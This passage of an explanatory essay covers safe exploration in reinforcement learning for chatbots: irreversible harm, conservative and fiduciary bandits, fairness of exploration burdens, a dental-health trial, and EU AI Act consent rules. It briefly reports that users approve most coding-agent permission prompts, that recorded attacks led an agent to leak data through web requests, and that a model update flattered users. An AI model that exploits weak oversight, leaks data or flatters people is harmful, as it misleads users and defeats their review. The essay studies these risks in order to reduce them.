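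Liaw and Plaut (2025) argue in *Learning When Not to Learn* that bandit theory, by bounding rewards, assumes every error is recoverable. Conservative bandits make the same assumption when they limit the loss from a single decision. Liaw and Plaut instead study an agent that can abstain, for a reward of 0, or act, for a reward of at most 1 but with no lower limit. The possible loss from acting grows as the situation becomes less familiar.

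An agent that always acts on its first decision can provably have infinite expected regret if extremely unfamiliar situations are common enough. The proof also covers an agent that acts with a fixed positive probability, as epsilon-greedy does. Cutting ε from 1% to 0.1% doesn't help, because a tenth of an infinite expected loss is still infinite. Real losses are finite, but the result shows why a small ε doesn't protect users when nobody knows how large the worst loss might be.

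The paper's algorithm acts only when the situation is fairly familiar and the evidence doesn't already show that acting does harm. It needs a harmless way to abstain, and it learns nothing while abstaining. If every situation is very unfamiliar, no algorithm can do well, and the agent should always abstain.

### Being able to return

Researchers represent lasting effects with a Markov decision process (MDP), in which each action brings a reward and also affects the agent's next state. Most exploration methods for MDPs assume that the agent can get from any state to any other, a property called ergodicity. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, informally describe an ergodic world as one where "any mistake can be forgiven eventually". The assumption fails for a robot helicopter, which may not be able to fly again after a crash.

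Moldovan and Abbeel therefore let an agent explore only if it can probably get back. The designers choose a home state and a safety level δ. Exploration may end at any moment, and the agent then switches to a return policy. An exploration policy is δ-safe if there is a return policy for which

probability of reaching home from wherever exploration stopped ≥ δ

For the shop, the home state could be that the customer has their order, their money and access to their account. Suppose the agent is testing whether customers with late parcels would rather cancel and reorder. It can reinstate a cancelled order only if the item is still in stock, which is true 95% of the time. Trying a cancellation is then safe at δ = 0.9 but not at δ = 0.99.

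The agent also has to know how to undo an action. Suppose that only one company, either the warehouse or the payment company, can restore a cancelled order, that each is equally likely to be the right one, and that asking the wrong one closes the case for good. The order can always be restored, but the agent will succeed only half the time. Moldovan and Abbeel count such a cancellation as unsafe, because they require a single policy for undoing it to work across the possibilities the agent considers likely.

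Safety also depends on the whole policy, not just on single actions. One wrong password does no harm, but five may lock a customer out of their account, so a list of permitted actions can't express this limit.

Deciding whether any δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. Moldovan and Abbeel use a stricter condition that is easier to compute but also rules out some safe exploration. They tested it on a simulated rover exploring two square kilometres of Mars, where the rover could go down slopes it could not climb back up.

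| Safety level δ | Reduction in uncertainty about the terrain |
|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary exploration) | 3,214 |
| 0.98 | 7,680 |
| 0.90 | 12,660 |
| 0.70 | 35,975 |

The rover learned the least with ordinary exploration because it soon got stuck in a crater. Avoiding actions that can't be undone therefore helps a rover learn. It doesn't help a chatbot learn, because such actions harm the customer, while the chatbot moves on to the next conversation and keeps learning.

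A safety level that suits one rover may also be far too low for a service with many users. With a million conversations a day, a safety level of δ = 0.98 would allow the agent to leave 20,000 customers a day in a situation that cannot be reversed.

Exploration can cause harm even when the agent is certain to return to a safe state, because the states along the way may be dangerous. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) reports similar rover simulations, in which a method that considered only the ability to return and one that considered only the safety of each state both failed. In the same way, a conversational agent should never cause a patient to spend a frightening week without medicine, even if the patient recovers fully.

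### When the baseline doesn't refill the budget

Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, extend the conservative limit from bandits to MDPs. At every step t, they require

expected total reward of the policies used so far ≥ (1 − α) × expected total reward of the baseline

where both totals cover t steps from the same starting state. In a bandit, each baseline play adds to the exploration budget. In an MDP it may not, because the agent's earlier actions may have led to a state that the baseline would never have reached.

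Suppose the baseline satisfies 50% of customers in ordinary conversations and α is 0.1, so the floor is 0.45. An exploratory reply then makes a customer angry, and the baseline satisfies angry customers only 30% of the time. Each baseline reply to this customer subtracts 0.15 from the budget instead of adding 0.05. If the customer calms down after four replies, the budget has lost 0.6, which takes 12 ordinary replies to restore. If the customer stays angry, every further baseline reply subtracts another 0.15. The agent therefore has to evaluate where an exploratory action could lead before taking it.

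No algorithm can guarantee that the agent's actual rewards never fall below 90% of what the baseline would actually have earned, because even the best policy can be unlucky. Suppose the best policy satisfies 70% of customers and the baseline 50%, with independent outcomes. There is a 15% chance (0.3 × 0.5) that the best policy fails with the first customer and the baseline would have succeeded, which breaks the limit immediately. Allowing for luck would take a margin that grows like the square root of the number of decisions, or roughly 3,000 units after ten million decisions. Garcelon and colleagues therefore compare expected rewards, and their guarantee holds with high probability.

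Their algorithm works in stretches of many steps:

1. From the data so far, it works out which models of the MDP are plausible and finds the policy that looks best under the most optimistic of them.
2. It makes a pessimistic estimate of what this policy and all earlier ones earn.
3. If the limit would hold even on that estimate, it follows the new policy for the whole stretch. Otherwise it follows the baseline.

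Garcelon and colleagues tested the algorithm on a stock-control problem in which a manager reorders goods each month for a store with room for six items. The algorithm met the limit at every value of α they tried, while an unrestricted learner often broke it in the first 15,000 of 70,000 steps. Meeting the limit requires more time on the baseline, however. The bound on the number of baseline steps grows like √T over T steps, whereas the bound for Conservative UCB stays constant.

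The theory of conservative exploration assumes that mistakes are recoverable, as when a manager who runs out of stock can reorder next month. Formally, it assumes an ergodic MDP, and the bound on baseline steps contains the longest expected time that any policy takes to get from one state to another. If a state has no way out, that time is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing. Garcelon and colleagues leave open whether conservative exploration can do without this assumption. They also give a version for fixed-length episodes that always restart from the same state. Separate conversations with new customers roughly fit this version, but a customer who returns after losing money does not start from the same state as before.

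### Ten people a day

Suppose a random action causes permanent harm with probability q. The probability that random actions cause none in T independent decisions is

(1 − εq)^T

In the running example, suppose the dangerous battery advice permanently injures one in 500 of the people who get it. One random draw in 20 picks that advice, so the probability q that a random draw causes a permanent injury is 1/20 × 1/500, or 0.0001. With ε = 0.01 and ten million decisions a day, the expected number of permanent injuries is 0.01 × 0.0001 × 10,000,000, or ten a day. The chance of a day without any is about 1 in 22,000.

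For a 95% chance of no injuries, the agent can make only about 513 random draws in total, however long it runs. At ε = 0.01, the large service makes that many in seven minutes, and a service with 10,000 decisions a day makes them in five days. The smaller service would injure one person every 100 days on average.

Shrinking ε creates a dilemma. Suppose that the agent makes a random draw at decision t with probability εₜ, that the draws are independent, and that q is constant.

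If the sum ε₁ + ε₂ + … is infinite, the agent makes infinitely many random draws, and permanent harm eventually happens with probability 1. If the sum is finite, the agent tries each action at random only finitely many times, so an unlucky early estimate can stay wrong forever and learning is not guaranteed.

Since "eventually" can be a very long time, the schedule's constants matter more in practice than whether the sum is infinite. With εₜ = 1/t the sum is infinite, but the agent makes only about 17 random draws in its first ten million decisions. The chance of permanent harm would not reach 50% until the number of decisions had more than 3,000 digits. However, the agent learns almost nothing from 17 draws among 20 replies. Auer and colleagues' schedule with d = 0.1 also has an infinite sum, but it makes about 164,000 draws in the first year, enough to injure about 16 people, nine of them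 on the first day.

A finite amount of exploration can still be useful. If the agent makes 10,000 random draws and then stops, it tries each reply about 500 times and injures one person on average. Those trials are enough to rule out the dangerous reply, but not to tell a 72% reply from a 70% one. The dilemma also disappears if q is zero, which is a reason to exclude harmful actions before the draw.

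### Agents that try everything

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves a related result for a much wider range of environments. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in any environment that a computer could simulate, it eventually does as well as possible from its current position. This requirement is weak in one respect, because an agent that has fallen into a trap meets it by doing as well as it can from inside the trap.

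The proof assumes that no course of action in the real environment leads to near-maximal reward forever. Suppose an agent tries some behaviour only five times. Its experience would also fit a different environment, where a sixth try brings maximal reward forever. The agent would do badly there because it never makes that sixth try, so it can't be asymptotically optimal. The same argument applies to any finite number of tries, so an asymptotically optimal agent must try every computable behaviour infinitely often from every recognisable situation that keeps recurring.

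If one of those behaviours has at least some fixed chance of causing an event, either the event eventually happens or it becomes inaccessible, meaning that the agent no longer gets recognisable opportunities to cause it. Cohen and colleagues apply this to the agent's own destruction, so the agent is eventually either destroyed or, in their terms, incapacitated.

The theorem applies equally to harming a user, but in this case designers want the harm to be inaccessible to the agent. An agent without access to customers' addresses can't disclose them, however much it explores. The theorem is therefore a reason to remove dangerous capabilities rather than trust an agent to learn not to use them.

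The result does not apply directly to epsilon-greedy, which is too simple to be asymptotically optimal in such general environments. Cohen and colleagues note that with ε = 1/t, the agent may miss features of its environment that appear more and more rarely. Designers can also reject asymptotic optimality as a goal, since a support agent doesn't have to perform optimally in every computable world. Cohen and colleagues consider it reasonable for an agent to stop exploring when the likely gain no longer justifies the risk.

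One proposed agent leaves exploration to a mentor, such as a human expert. The more the agent expects to learn from exploring, the more likely it is to let the mentor choose its action. In the long run, it performs at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it defers to the mentor falls to zero.

If one of two unknown actions leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, an agent with no outside help can learn which is which only by risking the worse one. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) make this point in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, and their agent asks a mentor when a situation is unlike those it has seen. They prove that both the agent's regret and its number of questions grow more slowly than the number of decisions.

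The guarantee weakens quickly as the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation increases. With n dimensions and T decisions, the regret bound grows like T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). Ignoring constants, the bound for ten million decisions is about 180,000 when n = 1 and 9.2 million when n = 100, which is hardly better than losing a full unit at every decision. Text embeddings often have hundreds of dimensions.

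### Asking the user first

An agent can ask for confirmation before it does something irreversible, but this works only if people read the request. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test in which 1,053 paid testers used the company's coding agent and saw one clearly dangerous command among the usual permission prompts. They rejected it 13.6% of the time. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

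The testers may have been less careful than usual because they weren't working on their own projects, but ordinary users also approve 97% of such prompts. If both rates applied to the ten injuries a day, between eight and nine would remain with confirmation and about one with the classifier.

Asking users for approval less often may help, since Anthropic found that they rejected 39% of the agent's plans but only 3% of individual permission requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had switched on automatic approval, and in 31, the prompts didn't make clear what the command would do. Asking too late is another weakness. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) found that most current agents ask only at the end of a task, after taking the steps.

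The agent can also ask itself whether to proceed before it acts. In *SEAM* (2026), researchers put this question to computer-use agents just before a harmful final click. This reduced harmful confirmations by 5 to 12 percentage points, but it made almost no difference when the crucial fact had appeared several steps earlier, in an email.

An agent can ask customers to confirm purchases, deletions and disclosures, but confirmation doesn't work for advice. Customers ask for advice because they don't know the answer, so the agent can't usefully ask whether they want advice that might be wrong.

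### Waiting and undoing

Zhai and colleagues point out that a better planner can't unsend an email, and suggest that designers postpone irreversible steps or add ways to compensate for them. The shop could hold every cancellation for a day before releasing the item to someone else. This would help customers who notice a mistake within the day, but make the others wait for their refunds. Advice takes effect as soon as the user acts on it, and delaying an answer about a swelling battery could itself cause harm.

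Undo functions cover less than they appear to. Waghmare and Sufi classified 536 software tools that agents can use. They rated 333 as having no effect on the outside world, 31 as exactly restorable and 115 as irreversible, with the rest in between. These ratings are provisional. One of the two researchers reviewed 148 of them with AI assistance, leaving 75 unchanged and moving 67 towards being harder to undo. Whether an action can be undone can also depend on the program. After closing a browser tab, they recovered an unsaved plain-text draft in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. In all three browsers, they lost an unsaved draft in a rich-text editor.

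*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with long-term memory, found that rollback is their rarest capability and that even fewer agents can reverse outside effects such as payments. An undo button that covers only some effects may encourage carelessness, so *Task-State Governance* (2026) proposes marking the steps that the button can't reverse. *Learning to Undo* (2025) warns that an estimator trained on an agent's own experience to predict which actions are reversible can systematically mistake irreversible actions for reversible ones.

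### Randomising only harmless choices

The most direct remedy is to randomise only choices whose effects are trivial or fully reversible, such as which clarifying question comes first. If q is truly zero for these choices, the agent can explore them forever. However, it will learn nothing about refunds, cancellations or medical advice from this exploration, and its greedy actions can still be irreversible.

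Actions that look harmless can also cause harm in combination. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) notes that the information needed to judge an action may lie outside it. For example, an agent that has read private data can leak it to an outsider through a request for a web page. When Waghmare and Sufi replayed recorded attacks on an agent, they found that a rule stopping only actions that change something would have caught 18 of 29 harmful actions. Also stopping outgoing requests after the agent had read data would have caught all 29, with only nine more interruptions across 1,209 harmless sessions.

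An agent trained in simulation can make irreversible mistakes there without harming real users. Designers can let it cancel simulated orders and give bad advice until it has learned the consequences. Plaut and colleagues object that a sufficiently general agent will still meet situations in deployment that its training didn't include, and that models often behave unpredictably in them. If a simulation covered 99.9% of the situations that arise, the large service would still make 10,000 decisions a day in situations the simulation didn't cover.

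## Who bears the cost: fairness, consent and the law

Even when a bad reply does no lasting damage, the customer who gets it rarely gains from what the agent learns. Regret, exploration budgets and cumulative limits all add up rewards over users, which is fair only if one person's gain can make up for another's loss.

Suppose 1,000 people each ask an agent 100 questions a year, and the baseline satisfies them 70% of the time, giving 70,000 satisfactory answers. If the agent may fall at most 1% below the baseline, it can lose 700 of these. It could spread the loss evenly, at an average of 0.7 answers per person, or it could give ten people useless replies all year, so that each loses 70, and treat the other 990 as before. Both meet the limit exactly. If the agent also learns enough from the ten to satisfy everyone else one percentage point more often, the others gain 990 satisfactory answers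 and the total ends up 290 above the baseline, even though the ten had no useful answers all year.

Epsilon-greedy doesn't single people out like this, because every decision has the same chance of being random, but the results are still unequal. If everyone in the running example has one conversation a week, the agent serves seven million people. Over a year, about 5.4 million of them never get the dangerous reply, while 1.6 million get it at least once, including some 200,000 who get it more than once. The stakes also differ, because advice to keep charging a battery is harmless if the battery is sound and a fire risk if it is swelling. This weakens the defence a company could offer, that the system is a fair lottery in which everyone runs the same risk.

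### Regular customers and one-time visitors

People who come back often can gain from exploration themselves. In the running example, they lose 0.0012 yeses per decision to random draws, but gain 0.02 per decision once the agent has found the 72% reply, after about ten hours. Someone who contacts the agent only once, during those ten hours, takes the loss without the later gain.

*The Externalities of Exploration and How Data Diversity Helps Exploitation* (Raghavan, Slivkins and colleagues, 2018) describes exploration as an externality, a side effect that one party imposes on another. Future users impose it on the current user, because without them the agent would have no reason to pass over the action that looks best. *Questioning the assumptions behind fairness solutions* (Overdorf, Kulynych and colleagues, 2018) lists this shifting of risk onto users among the common externalities of systems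 that optimise themselves on live feedback.

People who explore can fare much worse than those who benefit from what they learn. Jung, Kannan and Lutz (2020), in *Quantifying the Burden of Exploration and the Unfairness of Free Riding*, compare a person who explores alone with a free rider who learns by watching, such as a diner who avoids bad meals by reading restaurant reviews. The lone explorer's regret grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of decisions. The free rider's regret stays below a fixed amount, as long as the explorer tries every action often enough. If the explorer's average regret shrinks towards zero, the free rider needs to see only how often the explorer chooses each action, not the rewards.

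The company, rather than its chatbot's users, can decide which accounts receive exploratory actions. Suppose it explores only on free accounts and gives paying customers the greedy action. By the Lai and Robbins formula, even with a very efficient learner, the free accounts would lose about 1,300 yeses over their first ten million decisions in the running example, and about 180 more over the next 90 million. With a fixed ε of 0.01, they would lose 12,000 in every ten million. The paying customers would get the improvements while losing almost nothing.

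Free riding works only between similar people. When users differ, Jung and colleagues require the free rider's features to be a combination, with small weights, of the explorers' features. A paying customer with a problem that no free user has would gain nothing from the free users' data. Similarly, a company that exempts vulnerable people from exploration spares them the random replies, but its agent then learns little about what helps them.

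### Learning without random draws

A purely greedy agent gives every user the reply it estimates to be best. Raghavan and colleagues find conditions under which such an agent also learns nearly as well as possible. They assume that the agent updates its estimates in batches, that small random noise affects each feature of an action separately, and that an action's expected reward is a weighted sum of its features, with the same unknown weights for every action.

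Under these conditions, its regret, averaged over prior beliefs about the weights, is within logarithmic factors of the lowest any algorithm could achieve on the same problem. It grows at most like T^(1/3) over T decisions. Ignoring constants and logarithms, that is about 215 for ten million decisions, compared with 3,200 for the √T of many standard guarantees. This works because the noise keeps changing the features of whichever action looks best, so data from one action also provide information about the others.

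The shop's agent might meet these conditions if it described each reply by features such as the expected delay. Queues for human staff vary in length during the day, so a handover would sometimes look best and the agent would try it without a random draw. But if each of the five replies has its own unknown success rate, the features never vary, and two unlucky failures can stop the agent from ever trying the handover again. Independent noise in every feature is also a strong assumption for text, since the numbers in an embedding tend to change together when the wording changes.

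A greedy agent can also do harm. It will send a dangerous reply to everyone if that reply has the highest estimated reward, although it doesn't put current users at risk for the sake of later ones.

Exploration can also shift harm from one group to another. Raghavan and colleagues construct a case, inspired by driving directions, in which LinUCB's regret on a minority of users stays constant if it serves them alone but grows like √T if it also serves the majority. More data can make things worse for the minority. Suppose most customers can get only reply A, while a minority can get A or B. LinUCB gives a bonus to actions with little evidence, and the majority's feedback soon removes A's bonus. The agent then tries B on the minority more often than it would if it served the minority alone.

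In a slight variation of this case, the majority's data help the minority instead of harming it. No algorithm can match the better of the two outcomes in every case. Under the noise conditions, the harm to the minority almost disappears if the agent is greedy.

### A guarantee for each user

Bahar, Ben-Porat and colleagues (2019), in *Fiduciary Bandits*, give a guarantee to each user separately. In law, a fiduciary has to act in the client's interest using everything they know. Applied strictly, this duty allows only the greedy action. Bahar and colleagues relax it so that the system can still explore. Given everything the system knows, the lottery it runs for each user must satisfy

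expected reward of the lottery ≥ expected reward of the default action

The default is what users would choose on their own. Unlike a conservative limit, this condition permits no loss, and gains for earlier users can't offset a loss for the current one.

In their example, nobody has tried any of three actions. The default is equally likely to be worth any whole number from 0 to 30, the second action any from 0 to 20, and the third any from 0 to 10, so the expected values are 15, 10 and 5. The first user gets the default, and the system observes its value.

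- If it is worth more than 10, the system can't explore at all, because both alternatives have lower expected values.
- If it is worth 5 or less, the system can try both alternatives.
- If it is worth 8, the system can try the second action. It can try the third only as part of a lottery, such as a 60% chance of the second and a 40% chance of the third, which has an expected value of exactly 8.

Suppose the default is worth 8 and the second action turns out to be worth 9. The system can now give each new user a 25% chance of the third action and a 75% chance of the second, which again has an expected value of 8. The user gives up an expected value of 1 compared with the best known action, but can expect to do no worse than without the system.

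The guarantee can greatly reduce the reward a system earns. In the worst case with 20 actions and rewards from 0 to 20, an unrestricted system earns more than 12 times as much as one bound by the guarantee. When the alternatives have evenly spread rewards and the default is expected to be only slightly better, the unrestricted system earns at most 8/7 times as much.

For a chatbot, the natural default is the existing policy. If the greedy reply in the running example is also the default, even the small average loss at ε = 0.01 violates the condition, so ε has to be 0. Once the agent has found the 72% reply, its greedy choice has an expected reward 0.02 above the default's on every decision. A uniform draw lowers expected reward by 0.134 relative to that choice, so ε can be as high as 15%. The agent could then send the dangerous reply about 75,000 times a day while each user's expected reward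 never falls below that of the default.

Bahar and colleagues also define a stricter condition, under which every action the user might receive must itself have an expected reward at least as high as the default's. In the three-action example, this rules out the third action when the default is worth 8. In the chatbot, it rules out the dangerous reply once the agent has a realistic estimate of that reply's reward. It also rules out all the replies that succeed 60% of the time, so the agent can explore only replies that already look at least as good as the default.

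Two of the guarantee's assumptions don't fit a chatbot. The first is that rewards are fixed, so one try shows what an action is worth to everybody. With a chatbot, one customer's click is weak evidence of what the next customer will do. The second is that the system has correct prior beliefs about every untried action. If it believes an untested reply succeeds 75% of the time and the true figure is 10%, the reply can meet the guarantee by the system's own calculation, but the customer will probably still get a bad answer.

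Another version is for users who can refuse a recommendation. The system divides users into groups and explores on one randomly chosen member of each. Following the recommendation is in everyone's interest because no user knows whether they were chosen. This gets users to cooperate, but a user who learned that their reply was exploratory might well decline it.

### Seventy-nine toothbrushes

Participants in health trials agree beforehand to receive actions that an algorithm chooses partly at random. *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes Oralytics, which uses an app and a sensor-equipped toothbrush to encourage people at risk of dental disease to brush their teeth well. Oralytics is not a chatbot, but it learns with a form of contextual bandit with Thompson sampling.

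The trial ran from September 2023 to July 2024 with 79 patients from dental clinics in Los Angeles, each taking part for 70 days. Twice a day, an hour before each patient's usual brushing times, the algorithm decided whether to send a motivational message, for a total of about 11,000 decisions. The reward was based on how well the patient then brushed, minus a penalty for messages likely to make later ones less effective. A university ethics board approved the protocol and the consent procedure, and the researchers registered the trial in advance.

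The algorithm always sent a message with a probability between 0.2 and 0.8. Epsilon-greedy with two actions would have the same limits at ε = 0.4, a rate 40 times higher than in the running example. The researchers set this range so that they would have enough data on both actions to compare them. The participants' main protection was the choice of actions. Too many messages might annoy people until they ignored them or dropped out, and too few would give them less help, but neither was likely to injure anyone. Trella, Nahum-Shani and colleagues (2024) note in *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials* that if an action could have harmful side effects, as giving a drug might, the patient's current state would restrict which actions were available.

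Trella, Ghosh and colleagues (2024) also planned for failures. In *Effective Monitoring of Online Decision-Making Algorithms in Digital Intervention Implementation*, they sort problems into three levels. Red problems affect participants or the scientific value of the data and need immediate attention, yellow ones stop the algorithm from learning or personalising, and green ones only need documenting. Every morning, the system prepared a 70-day message schedule for each participant, which the app could follow if the connection failed.

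| Problem in Oralytics | People affected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm's server down, two days in November and two in January | 23 and 24 | App followed the last saved schedule |
| Database could not be read, on three days | 1, 1 and 5 | System sent each message with probability 0.5 |
| No data on app use, on eight days | 1 each day | Algorithm left the affected data out of its updates |
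| Blank message schedules | Some participants | Staff noticed, and engineers fixed it the next business day |
| Data saved incorrectly | 7 | Researchers left these participants out of their analysis |

When the algorithm couldn't compute a schedule, it chose between the two actions at random, with equal probability, for every message. This was a reasonable fallback because both actions were acceptable. A support agent whose possible replies include a dangerous one would need to stop choosing at random when something fails.

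MiWaves, a similar trial by some of the same researchers, aimed to reduce cannabis use among 122 people aged 18 to 25. On the first day, staff removed some fraudulent participants but the algorithm didn't receive the update, so it gave one participant the treatment meant for another. The team fixed the error within a day. Participants only received or missed a message wrongly, but a similar error in a support agent could show one customer another customer's order.

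Trella and colleagues tested whether Oralytics had learned anything by simulating the trial 500 times with messages having no effect in a given situation. The results suggest that the algorithm correctly learned to send messages in the evening to people who had brushed poorly, received few messages and not opened the app, and to hold back in the morning from people who had already brushed well, received several messages and opened the app. In a third situation, the apparent learning was probably due to chance.

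Even in this trial, the burden fell more heavily on some people than on others. The trial took on about five participants every two weeks and used everyone's data to update a single policy, so the first participants got a policy based on less data than the last did. But they had agreed to take part in research, and the researchers did some of the learning without them. *Reproducible workflow for online AI in digital health* (Ghosh, Gullapalli and colleagues, 2025) describes how teams test candidate algorithms on simulated participants, built from earlier trial data, before using them with real people.

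### When a product test is research

Most companies that test products on their users don't ask for consent to each test. *Ethical Considerations When Companies Study* (Meyer, 2018) reports that by 2016, Google was running more than 10,000 experiments a year, and a typical user of Microsoft's Bing was taking part in about 15 on any given day. *Experiments and Consent* (jefftk, 2019) points out that informed consent is the norm in medicine and academic research, but in most other fields it is neither required nor customary.

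Bird, Barocas and colleagues (2016), in *Exploring or Exploiting*, argue that systems which run experiments by themselves raise new questions about their design, their effects on users and whether the usual safeguards still work. They apply three principles of research ethics:

- Respect for persons means protecting users' autonomy. Someone who doesn't know that a reply was random can't decide whether to accept that risk.
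- Beneficence means minimising the risk to users, for example by taking the dangerous reply off the list.
- Justice means distributing the risk fairly. A company that explores only on free accounts would have to explain why those users should carry the risk for everyone.

An ethics board can approve a comparison of two fixed treatments, but a bandit keeps changing how often people get each one. To address this, the Oralytics researchers preregistered the algorithm along with the rest of the intervention and avoided unplanned changes during the trial.

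One argument against requiring consent for tests is that companies already "experiment" on people whenever they introduce a product without knowing the consequences. In *Please experiment on us*, Collins (2015) quotes Michelle Meyer and Christopher Chabris making this point. In an example from the Petrie-Flom Center (2015), a chief executive wants to encourage employees to save by telling them what their colleagues do. If she sends every employee the same letter, she will never really know whether it helped or hurt. She can find out by including the information in only half the letters, but telling employees about the comparison beforehand would change how they behave.

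The argument reveals a real inconsistency, since people often object to a random comparison of two policies even when they would accept either one for everyone. The GPT-4o update also gives the argument some support, because OpenAI's full release exposed far more people to flattery than the small test before it.

Linnet Taylor draws the opposite conclusion in *AI Lacks Ethic Checks for Human Experimentation* (Issues in Science and Technology). She agrees that releasing generative AI is an experiment on the public, so she wants regulators to extend the definition of experimentation to cover it. She argues that current rules leave individuals with much of the responsibility for safety, even though they are the subjects of the experiment and often can't see it. On this view, the fact that companies also release untested products is a reason to regulate both.

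Meyer and Chabris's argument works best when nobody knows which option is better. NJFun's designers randomised only between prompts that experts disagreed about, so no caller got a choice that the designers knew to be worse. Epsilon-greedy keeps choosing at random even after the uncertainty is gone. In the running example, nearly all of the first day's dangerous replies come after the agent has strong evidence against them, so the company can't defend them by saying it needed to learn whether they were worse.

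Biased results are also less of a concern for a chatbot, because a company can tell users that replies sometimes vary for testing without saying which ones are random. NJFun's callers knew that the system might change its behaviour, and the researchers still learned a better policy from their calls.

A service could explore only on volunteers. Suppose 1% of users in the running example agree and the agent explores on them with ε = 0.1. It then learns as fast as it would with ε = 0.001 for everyone, which is practical for a large service but far too slow for a small one. Volunteers may differ from other customers, so the reply that works best for them may not be best for everybody. They also run ten times the risk per decision that they would at ε = 0.01, so the company should still remove the dangerous reply before exploring.

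### What EU law requires

European law requires consent for some tests of AI on the public. Article 60 of the EU AI Act governs real-world tests of high-risk systems outside regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised schemes for trying out new systems. It originally covered only systems listed in the Act's Annex III, such as those used for recruitment, credit scoring and marking exams. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments in force since July 2026, extended it to AI covered by the product-safety laws in Section A of Annex I, such as those on medical devices and toys.

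Companies can run these tests only before they place the system on the market or put it into service. The Act defines such a test as temporary, so an agent that keeps exploring on customers after release doesn't qualify.

| System | Test before release | Exploration after release |
|---|---|---|
| General chatbot or shop's support agent, with no high-risk purpose | Outside Article 60 | Outside Article 60 |
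| Chatbot that screens job applicants | Covered | Outside Article 60 |
| High-risk chatbot regulated as a medical device | Covered since the Omnibus | Outside Article 60 |

Whether Article 60 applies depends on the purpose the provider intends, including what it states in its instructions and advertising. A general chatbot therefore falls outside Article 60 unless its provider intends it for a high-risk use. Article 60 does not require a shop to ask for consent before its agent makes random draws, though other rules can still apply, including the Act's bans on certain practices and the law on personal data.

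For the tests it does cover, Article 60 sets conditions much like those of a clinical trial. The company must submit a plan to the national market supervisor, and the plan counts as approved if the authority doesn't respond within 30 days, unless national law provides otherwise. Qualified people must oversee the test, and the company must protect participants who are vulnerable because of age or disability. If a serious incident occurs, the company must report it and either reduce the danger immediately or suspend the test. It is also liable for any damage under the ordinary liability rules.

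A test can last six months and can be extended once by another six. Even with the extension, it would be too short for a service with 1,000 conversations a day, which needs more than a year to compare its replies at ε = 0.01.

The EU AI Act's Article 61, which applies from 2 August 2026 under the Act's timetable, sets out what consent involves. Before taking part, people must receive clear information about the nature and purpose of the test, its conditions and expected duration, and their rights. The information must also cover "possible inconvenience", a term that understates what could go wrong when a medical chatbot tries an unfamiliar answer. People can refuse, or withdraw at any time without giving a reason or suffering a disadvantage, and they can have their personal data deleted if they withdraw. Withdrawal doesn't affect what the company has already done, so the company probably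 doesn't have to undo what the agent has already learned from them. It also doesn't have to reveal which replies were random.

The one exception to consent is in law enforcement, where a company can test without it if asking would make the test impossible. The test must then have no negative effect on the people involved, and the company must delete their data afterwards.

Besides consent, Article 60 requires that the system's predictions, recommendations or decisions "can be effectively reversed and disregarded". A recruiter can ignore a chatbot's ranking of job applicants and reread the applications, at least until the company has hired someone else. Medical advice is harder to reverse, because a patient may act on it before any correction arrives. The requirement covers the system's outputs, not all their consequences, so a company might argue that a correction is enough. But "effectively"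 suggests that the correction has to arrive while it can still make a difference, which would require a delay before the patient acts or a clinician who checks the advice first.
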